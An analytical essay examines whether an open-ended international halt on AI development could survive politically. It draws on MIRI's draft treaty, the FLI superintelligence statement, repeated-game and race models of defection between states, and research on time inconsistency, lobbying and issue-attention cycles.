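# Could an open-ended global halt on AI development survive politically?

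## What an open-ended halt is and how its proponents say it would end

An open-ended halt on AI development is a ban on building more capable AI that has no end date and no agreed test for lifting it. The researchers and campaigners who support one believe that AI companies are on course to build systems nobody can control, and that learning to build them safely could take decades. They want governments to stop the work everywhere until it can resume without catastrophe. No government has agreed to this. The existing proposals are a magazine article, a petition and a draft agreement between states, and all three explain how the halt would start much more clearly than how it would end.

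Proponents fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody can reliably measure how close a given model is to that, so proposals for a halt usually limit training compute, which is easier to count. Developers train a model by making an enormous number of small numerical adjustments on specialised chips until it performs well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and large training runs need thousands of expensive chips that inspectors can find and monitor.

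A halt would need monitoring because it only works if nearly everyone keeps it. Defection means breaking the halt, openly or in secret, while others still keep it. For example, a company defects if it trains a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, and so does a government that lets it. The defection payoff is what the defector expects to gain.

### Halts, pauses and slowdowns

A pause is a stop intended to be temporary, whether one company adopts it or many states do. A slowdown, or pacing, deliberately reduces the speed of development without stopping it. In public debate, people have confused pauses and slowdowns with a halt since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

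*Pause For Thought* (2023) describes a debate held that year among forecasters, researchers and activists who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause meant. Many of them had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, yet the organisers could find nobody to argue for that version. Some wanted to wait until just before dangerous AI arrived, then pause for as long as the leading developers' head start allowed, so if China were two years behind, the pause would last slightly less than two years. Others wanted to stop only until governments had set up a regulator for new models. Each of these pauses would end at a defined point, whether after six months, when the lead ran out, or when the regulator was in place. The total stop that a few participants favoured had no defined end, though most people in the debate assumed that any stop would have to be temporary, because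 computers would one day be good enough to train dangerous AI on a laptop.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done the most to define a total stop. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define a "Halt" as a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They distinguish this from an "Off Switch", the legal and technical machinery that would let governments stop AI development if they chose. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary could still want the switch. They also distinguish a short-term pause from a long-term moratorium, which might take decades of research to end.

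Exit criteria are more exact than a goal such as "justified confidence" because they specify the conditions for loosening or lifting a halt and name who judges whether the world has met them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls a condition that loosens a limit by one step a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement a termination condition. Finke also observes that the way such limits would end "has received little attention", because early work naturally concentrated on the restrictions.

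### The fullest draft

In November 2025 a MIRI team set out a plan for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join over time. The two countries would make up its Executive Council, which would set policy and could later admit more members. A technical body under a director-general would run inspections and propose changes to the detailed rules, and either council member could veto that body's decisions.

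The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may refuse. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Further training of existing models has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP, because developers have published many of these models for anyone to download and can't withdraw the copies.

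These limits would immediately constrain AI development. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the training limit. Developers could not train successors to these models, though people could keep using them.

To make the limits checkable, the draft requires anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) to keep the chips in declared and monitored facilities. The threshold is sixteen because a hidden cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, which is tolerable, but about two years to reach 10^24.

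Limits on compute alone would become less effective over time, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. The draft therefore also restricts research on more powerful or more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across sites that inspectors cannot see, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal. Scher, the plan's lead author, has defended the research restrictions more cautiously than any other part. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) granted that banning AI research is "a little crazy" and named verifying such a ban as one of the plan's weak points.

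Scher argues for stopping far short of superintelligence by comparing the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so the sensible thing is to brake now. The same uncertainty makes it hard to know when to resume development, since a halt does not by itself show where the danger begins.

Scher and colleagues describe a halt lasting "potentially decades". They accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Some companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly and more capable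 ones would be more dangerous to build. In either case, someone would have to be confident that the AI doing the research was itself trustworthy. These are reasons to be ready to wait decades, not proof that the wait must last that long, and Scher and colleagues design the agreement so that leaders could later settle on a shorter halt.

### What would end it

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last "until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest what that might involve:

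- a strong field of alignment research, with a record over years of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a single development project, monitored globally, that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add their own conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power or relations between states. The authors write that the exact details "remain open to debate."

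This list appears in the paper's description of the plan but in none of the fifteen articles. The articles set an "unlimited" duration, require a review conference every three years, and let the Executive Council make amendments by consensus. An appendix sketches six stages toward superintelligence. In stage five, with the agreement in force, the world works on the unsolved problems. In stage six, it applies the solutions and builds superintelligence safely. The halt would end with the move from stage five to stage six, but the appendix gives no test for when to make that move.

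Earlier and shorter calls for a halt are even vaguer about how it would end. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, responded in *TIME* to the letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky 2023), he called for a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on compute that would fall over the years as algorithms improved. He guessed that the safety work might take thirty years or more, but gave no way of recognising when it was finished. His estimate was based on the more than sixty years it took to get from the first notion of AI to the systems of 2023. Making superhuman AI safe, he wrote, "could very reasonably take at least half that long".

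The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has been signed by more than 71,000 people. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met: "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". "Not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could meet them and still keep the ban. The first condition requires more than a finding that safe methods exist, because "will be done safely" is a forecast of how developers will behave. MIRI's list has no equivalent to the second, although Scher and colleagues present their draft as an example of what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice.

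People sympathetic to the Statement disagree about whether it calls for a moratorium. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a "Superintelligence Moratorium". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell's reading has some merit, because the Statement forbids superintelligence but leaves the rest of AI development alone, whereas MIRI's draft forbids work leading toward superintelligence and would have stopped much of the industry on the day it took effect.

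### Why a goal is not yet an exit criterion

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces an exchange about the Statement's clause on lifting the ban. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, said that a flat "we shouldn't do this ever" would have passed without complaint. He objected to "until proven safe" because he found it unclear how the research needed to prove safety could continue under the ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

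Defenders of the Statement replied that it sets out a shared aim and leaves the policy for later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of a petition, but a weaker defence of a halt already in force, because somebody has to decide when to lift it. By then, the halt would need a measure, a judge and a default rule for what happens if nobody acts.

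The measure is the hardest of them. A "years-long" record of solved alignment problems could mean three years or thirty, and it would have to come from the models that the halt permits. Yet Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems. A spotless record on weak models might therefore be poor evidence about strong ones, which the halt forbids anyone to build. Proof is probably too much to ask. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, does not think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, which someone would have to set. Public buy-in is no easier to define. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever.

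The Statement does not specify who would judge whether its conditions had been met, whose consensus counts, or whether the public in question is one country's or the world's. The MIRI draft at least names a body with the power to act, the Executive Council, but no article requires the council to consult scientists or apply the suggested conditions. Handing the decision to a panel of experts would not remove the difficulty because, as Finke notes, governments would still have to specify what they were asking the panel.

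The draft is most definite about what happens if the United States and China disagree. The ban continues, because its duration is unlimited and every amendment needs consensus. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The same rule also makes the limits harder to tighten. The director-general can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

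Any state may also withdraw without the others' consent, on twelve months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must then hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains exposed to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if it continues towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. The barriers would presumably be weaker still against the United States or China, the two founders, so although the halt continues by default on paper, it lasts only while both choose to stay.

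### Does the draft have an exit plan?

Some critics who share MIRI's fears say the draft would require governments to stop AI development without setting out what would let them restart it. They also say its ban on AI research would slow the safety work needed to end the halt. They argue that researchers need compute, money and capable models to experiment on, as well as time. These critics would rather let development continue slowly under joint control, an approach they call Plan A.

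Proponents reply that the draft creates a governing body that can change the rules. Once researchers bring it credible safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe to build), it can judge them with far more knowledge than anyone writing the criteria today. A safety team that needs a bigger experiment can ask permission to run one. The draft partly supports this, since the technical body may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, including training runs above the 10^24 limit, subject to the council's veto. Critics answer that a body that starts approving new systems has more or less adopted Plan A, but later and with less safety research to draw on.

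The defenders are right that someone would have the power to end the halt, but the agreement sets no criteria for using that power. The council could lift the ban in its second year because both governments wanted the economic growth, with no alignment problem solved, and this would not breach the agreement. It could also keep the ban for fifty years after the danger had passed because one member expected to fall behind once development resumed and withheld its consent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement forgoes beneficial AI and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, and both harms would grow with every year of an unnecessary ban. Leaving the exit to discretion may still be the best anyone can do at this stage of knowledge, but the length of the halt would then depend on politics at least as much as on the state of alignment research.

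Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. They imagine leaders weighing the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence anyway against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building it themselves. Over decades, several pressures would bear on that choice. AI companies and their investors would have a commercial interest in resuming work, and could lobby for exceptions, delays or repeal. The public might lose patience with a ban that succeeds when nothing happens, while the medicines and incomes people had expected from AI failed to arrive. The leaders who signed would leave office, and their successors might never have felt the fear that led to the agreement. The payoff from defecting might also grow every year, as forbidden systems became cheaper to build and a head start over everyone still waiting became more valuable.

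## Why rival states might break a halt as the reward for doing so grows

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has a standard model of rivals who keep a promise that no court can enforce. The model shows why two states might honour a halt for years, and how much the reward for breaking it would have to grow before they did so.

### A halt as a repeated game

In a simple model, two states choose every year between restraining AI development and racing. Each gets a yearly payoff of R if both restrain and P if both race. A state that breaks the halt alone gets T, while the one still restraining gets the lowest payoff. If T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. If they chose only once, both would race, because racing gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both restrained.

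Choosing again every year lets each state threaten the other. Suppose each restrains for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other breaks the halt. Breaking it then brings a gain of T − R for one year and a loss of R − P in every year after that. How much the later losses matter depends on the discount factor, which is the value a state puts today on a payoff of 1 due next year. Restraint holds if:

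discount factor ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, restraining forever is worth 30 in today's terms. Breaking the halt is worth 14, with 5 from this year and 9 from all the later years of racing. The formula requires a discount factor of only 0.5, so the halt is safe by a wide margin.

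Now let T grow by 30% a year and leave everything else alone.

| Years into the halt | T | Discount factor needed | Is 0.9 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 4 | 14.3 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 5 | 18.6 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 6 | 24.1 | 0.91 | No |

In year 6, the reward for breaking the halt, T, rises above 21, and a state then does better by breaking the halt than by keeping it. This happens only because T has grown, since the states are as patient as they were at the start and value the halt just as much.

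If both states can see this coming, they won't wait for year 6. They know that both will race in that year whatever has happened before. (This ignores arrangements in which they take turns to break the halt, which would defeat its purpose.) So nothing deters either of them in year 5, because the punishment for breaking the halt is a race that is coming anyway. Each compares 18.6 with 3 and breaks it. The same reasoning then applies to year 4 and to every earlier year, so both break the halt in the first year, even though doing so then yields only 5. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) states the general result: if both players know how many rounds remain, the only stable outcome is defection in every round.

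### What cartels do in a boom

Economists have found a similar strain in cartels, groups of firms that tacitly agree to keep prices high although each could gain by undercutting the rest. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high. The working paper behind the article, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), explains why. If ten firms share a market equally, one that cuts its price slightly can take all the customers and earn about ten times its usual profit until the others respond. A boom increases that gain. It doesn't change average demand in later periods, so the punishment, which is the loss of future cartel profits, stays the same.

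A cartel that understands this survives the boom by colluding less, lowering its price until cheating no longer pays. Rotemberg and Saloner find this pattern in American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the price of cement. A later test across manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, gives the theory mixed support. It finds little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, but prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere.

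States could copy the cartels by allowing each other more AI as the temptation grew. In the worked example, if permitted AI raised R from 3 to 5, the halt would survive until T passed 41, in year 9. But a cartel only has to survive a boom, after which demand falls. In the example T never falls, so the states would have to keep loosening the halt, and each loosening would have to be safe.

### What else might hold the halt together

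Uncertainty about when the halt will end helps sustain it, because unraveling starts from a known date. Suppose instead that the halt has a 5% chance each year of collapsing for some outside reason. The states can still cooperate, but each puts less weight on later years, because the halt may not last that long. This lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.855, so restraint fails in year 5 instead of year 6, which is still much better than failing at once. But if both states are certain that T will have passed the ceiling by year 10 at the latest, they can reason backwards from that year.

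Faster detection helps more. In the example, the breaker enjoys T for a full year before its rival reacts. If inspectors caught the breach after three months, and the gains from breaking the halt built up steadily over the year, restraint would survive until T reached about 78, in year 11. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) answers critics who call AI agreements unstable by arguing that a state that detects a defection can abandon the agreement at once, so the defector gains little.

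Heavier penalties have a similar effect. If sanctions changed the breaker's payoff in each year after a break from 1 to −5, the ceiling would be 75, which T also passes in year 11. All these measures raise the ceiling once, but T grows every year, so at 30% growth, doubling the ceiling delays the point at which T passes it by only a little over two and a half years. A halt could be permanent only if T stopped growing before it reached the ceiling.

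Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to a pause. Neither improves its AI during the pause, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later a secret project starts, therefore, the less time it needs to overtake the frozen leader. It would need twelve months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to make cheating unattractive, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the price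 rules out a pause from the start.

A halt is harder to sustain between near-equal rivals. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two would never reach an agreement at the original monitoring price. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose, and Gan warns against reading them as a treaty's expected lifetime. The model's pause also begins late, when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. An earlier halt would presumably leave more time to respond. But the reward for breaking it would still grow under MIRI's draft, which tracks new chips without stopping factories from making them.

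Gan also shows why a threat to resume racing may not be credible. In one version of the model, an all-out race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader who discovers a secret project would rather stay paused than join the race, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The pause can then hold, but only until month 10.4, because the time the follower needs to catch up keeps shrinking.

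### A prize that ends the game

In the repeated game, a state that breaks the halt this year can still be punished next year. Superintelligence might change that. A state that built it first, and kept control of it, could perhaps prevent its rival from catching up or imposing sanctions.

In the worked example, a breaker who wins outright collects 5 every year forever, which is worth 50 today, against 30 for restraint. Greater patience doesn't make restraint the better choice, because a more patient state also values the permanent prize more. At the start of the halt, a state gains on average by breaking it if its chance of winning outright is above 44%. By year 5, when T has reached 18.6, a 2% chance is enough. These results depend on the assumption that the winner's advantage lasts forever and grows as fast as T.

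Abraham and colleagues build a milder version of this into their model. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In each round, there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, the two countries earn ordinary returns on gradual progress. They can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development gives them higher returns than racing each other. Under a halt, the first condition would become harder to meet as a country that broke the halt needed less time to reach AGI. The second may be harder to meet than in the model, because the careful option there is slower development, which still produces new products.

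*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a single round. Each team has some level of capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of capability and speed wins, and its chance of causing a disaster equals the share of safety it gave up. In one case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If capability and risk-taking matter equally for winning, the chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams each consider the other's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chance falls to zero, because neither finds the extra risk worth taking.

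In the same model, a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two hostile teams, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team with a close rival has more reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates the case for inspections. Inspectors who check that a rival is keeping the halt will also learn how close that rival is, which helps deterrence while the halt lasts but could make the race more dangerous if the halt fails.

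### If breaking the halt endangers the breaker

T may not be larger than R, contrary to the assumption so far that each state would like to break the halt if it could get away with it. In an example from *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), a country that rushes to superintelligence faces a 50% chance of human extinction, and a 60% chance if its rival gets there first. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. A country whose rival is rushing therefore has reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that.

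Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both sides prefer restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma. A treaty would then mainly have to assure each side that the other is complying, since neither would want to break a halt it believed was working.

The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deter a state from racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) puts the crossover at a 10% chance if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing. By its formulas, if two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize with little technological uncertainty,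 a joint pause becomes stable once losing control looks about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win looks good. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. For a state far behind, the threshold for joining a pause is higher, up to 4.2 times, because racing is its only chance of winning. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but the formulas also allow for conditions in which racing is the only stable outcome.

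This is the best reason to think a halt could last, because it removes the temptation to break it instead of outweighing that temptation. However, both governments have to believe in the danger, and keep believing in it throughout the halt. As Carlsmith points out, a government that doesn't think alignment is a real problem may rush whatever its rival does. If safety research went well, breaking the halt would also look less dangerous, so the halt could be most fragile once the research it was meant to allow had mostly succeeded. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a decade of research brings its apparent probability down from 20% to 5%. That is below the 10% at which trying to win becomes worth the risk, so the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues model only one round, but they expect something similar over time, with pausing rational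 until more safety is worth less than getting ahead of the opponent.

### Why the defection payoff would grow

More chips and better algorithms are the two reasons to expect T to grow, as it does in Gan's model. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may train a model without approval if it takes less than 10^22 FLOP, and no one may use more than 10^24. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to train a given model threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP when the halt begins would take about 4 × 10^21 five years later, which is below the approval threshold. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, could train it in about three days.

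Dozens of models like that one already exist, so it would not be alarming in itself. But a training run a thousand times larger, at 10^27 FLOP, would fall below the same threshold in about ten and a half years, and a halt might have to last for decades.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would also have to let people keep fewer unmonitored chips. If that allowance were cut threefold each year, sixteen chips would become five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of typical progress. Another such jump could give governments little warning that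 their limits had stopped working.

The draft's ban on research into better training methods is meant to cap T, the reward for breaking the halt. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Intelligence agencies would watch for forbidden projects, inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers would have a protected way to report violations. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

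Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects a halt of several decades to be hard to sustain. Governments can trace chips through a narrow supply chain, but research into algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent. As that research continues, any compute outside the halt's control can train more capable models. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a hidden project with a tenth of the compute once needed for a given model could train that model after just over two years. Carlsmith also points out that many actors could develop AI unsafely and that a new leader could take a country out of the agreement.

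AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more optimistic about policing research. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies in each other's countries and read their internal messages, code and computing logs. Most of these companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the evidence exists. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work on their own and how much computing power a company uses to run them. These limits would matter a great deal because counting skilled people offers little protection once AI can do the research itself.

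This would probably make it hard for a large, declared company to run a forbidden project. It would do less to stop a small group working elsewhere, and falling compute needs favour small groups. Still, even an imperfect research ban could be useful. If it slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the 10^27 run would take about 28 years to fall below the monitoring line, instead of ten and a half. Carlsmith's doubt is therefore a stronger objection to an open-ended halt than to one lasting twenty years.

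### From yearly risk to lifespan

These models can't predict when a real halt would fail, but a yearly risk of collapse adds up over decades. If the risk were 5% a year, a halt would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years, a 36% chance of surviving twenty and a 21% chance of surviving thirty. Thirty years is roughly how long Yudkowsky guessed the safety work might take. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay at about 2.3% a year.

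Assuming a steady risk of collapse is too optimistic if the reward for breaking the halt keeps growing. If the yearly risk starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year, the halt has a 51% chance of lasting ten years, not much worse than under a steady risk, but only an 8% chance of lasting twenty. The risk could also fall if inspectors got better at catching cheats and governments came to trust each other to comply. A halt that faced a 5% yearly risk for its first decade and 1% for its second would have a 54% chance of lasting twenty years.

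## Why governments might abandon or prolong a halt at home

A government could drop a halt even while its rival kept to it, because governments lose elections and answer to companies and voters. Models of rival states leave this out when they treat each country as a single player whose goals stay the same. A halt could also outlast its purpose, because leaving a law in place is often easier than repealing it. Economists and political scientists have studied both tendencies, mostly in tax, welfare and environmental policy.

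### A promise worth making and later worth breaking

A government can have good reason to break a promise even if its aims haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there, but people know it will protect the houses once enough are standing, so they build anyway and the government ends up paying for the dams.

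Short-sightedness isn't the cause. The government in this example considers all the future effects of its decision. It ignores only the effect that people's expectation of the decision had on what they did earlier, because by then the houses are already there. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the best plan takes account of a product that the later government leaves out:

(effect of expected later policy on people's earlier choices) × (effect of those choices on welfare)

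Deciding afresh each time gives the best result only if this product is zero.

Under a halt, the chips and research teams that companies kept ready for a restart would be the equivalent of the houses. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the halt is worth 10 to a country. Lifting it is worth 6 if the companies have moved on to other work, and 15 if they are ready to resume. The government then keeps the halt in the first case and lifts it in the second. Companies that expect the government to lift the halt will stay ready, which gives it a reason to do so. This could happen under MIRI's draft, because it wouldn't stop chip production.

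Time inconsistency could also prolong a halt. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent, but once an invention exists, the public does better if anyone may copy it. Similarly, a government might promise AI companies that they can resume once they have worked out how to build powerful systems safely. After the companies had paid for that research, a government with nervous voters might prefer to keep both the results and the ban. Companies that expected this would spend less on safety research, which would prolong the halt because ending it depends on that research.

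Elections make promises harder to keep. Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect, so companies might start preparing for a restart as soon as an opponent of the halt looked likely to win. The leader who signed the agreement would be embarrassed to abandon it, but a successor could call it someone else's mistake. The successor would also have to defend the costs of the halt without much credit for starting it. Treaty records give some idea of how often new leaders drop inherited commitments.

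### Losers who organise and voters who move on

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. People who will benefit whether or not they contribute have reason to leave the work to others. The largest financial losses from a halt would fall on a fairly small number of AI companies, chipmakers and investors. Its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would be spread across everyone alive and people not yet born.

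A company that expected to make $10 billion from repeal of the halt would gain on average by spending $100 million on lobbying, even if this raised the chance of repeal by only two percentage points. A citizen who gave $20 to a campaign to keep the halt would barely change that chance.

Some of those who would lose from a halt work inside the government. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, thinks fear of falling behind drives militaries and governments to compete over AI (*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026). Defence officials would therefore have their own reasons to ask for exceptions. People could also oppose a halt sincerely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,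 Part 2”* (2026). He cites the technology's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

If the beneficiaries of a halt are too scattered to organise, as Olson's theory suggests, it is hard to see how they would get one in the first place. If a halt exists, they must have overcome this problem at least once, probably because something frightened them. The halt's survival would then depend on how long that fear lasts.

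Anthony Downs, an economist, thought such episodes were usually short. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of the 1972 article in which Downs described five stages of public interest in a problem:

1. Experts worry about it, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. Some dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that the government can fix it.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
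4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or avoid a subject they find threatening.
5. The problem drops out of the news, apart from occasional revivals.

A government would probably adopt a halt in the second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when the public is alarmed. It would then have to keep the halt through the third and fourth stages, as people realize what it requires them to give up and lose interest. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, believes the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If that is right, public alarm would have to last much longer than Downs expected, or something else would have to sustain the policy.

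AI only partly fits Downs's description of the problems that go through this cycle. Powerful groups benefit from AI development, as he would expect. But Downs had in mind problems like poverty, which hurt a minority badly while most people got on with their lives, and a catastrophe from superintelligence could hurt everyone. Before it happened, though, there might be no one suffering from it, which could make the danger easier to forget than poverty.

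A halt that worked would make forgetting even easier. *Cycles in environmental policy* (2020) quotes Mark Jaccard, a climate policy scholar, describing how tougher standards force companies to change their technology and the threat recedes. Afterwards, he says, "almost no one can say what technologies and what policies were involved." People who had lived with smog could at least compare the air before and after, but nobody could make such a comparison for a superintelligence disaster that never happened.

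We would expect twenty years without a catastrophe both if a halt had prevented one and if the danger had never been real. Those years alone shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger, but opponents could easily present them as proof that the fears were exaggerated. Supporters of the halt would have to rely on other evidence, such as failures in permitted models or the discovery of a secret project.

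### How a ban can outlive the alarm

Downs wrote that new agencies and programmes created in a burst of public concern "almost always persist" after it fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985), one of the few large tests of his theory, examined 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade for these changes, during or just after the height of public concern.

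After a peak, governments typically replaced organisations with new ones doing related work. In commerce, for example, replacements made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Across defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, organisational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood point out that a policy area now had its own agency, with employees who wanted to keep their jobs and clients who had benefits to lose.

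This is encouraging for anyone who wants a halt to last, but the evidence is indirect. The records start in 1933, so they cover only seven years before defence's peak in the 1940s. An agency can also survive while its policy changes. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, greatly changed its approach to the environment without much reorganisation. An AI inspectorate could stay open for decades while granting more and more exceptions.

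Legal procedure also protects a ban. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more actors with different aims have to agree. To repeal an American statute, Congress must normally pass a bill through both houses, which usually takes sixty votes in the Senate, and the president must sign it. A halt written into a statute could therefore survive a hostile president, while a new president could single-handedly revoke one imposed by executive order. In China, fewer independent actors can block a change in policy, so a halt there would depend more on what the Communist Party's leaders wanted.

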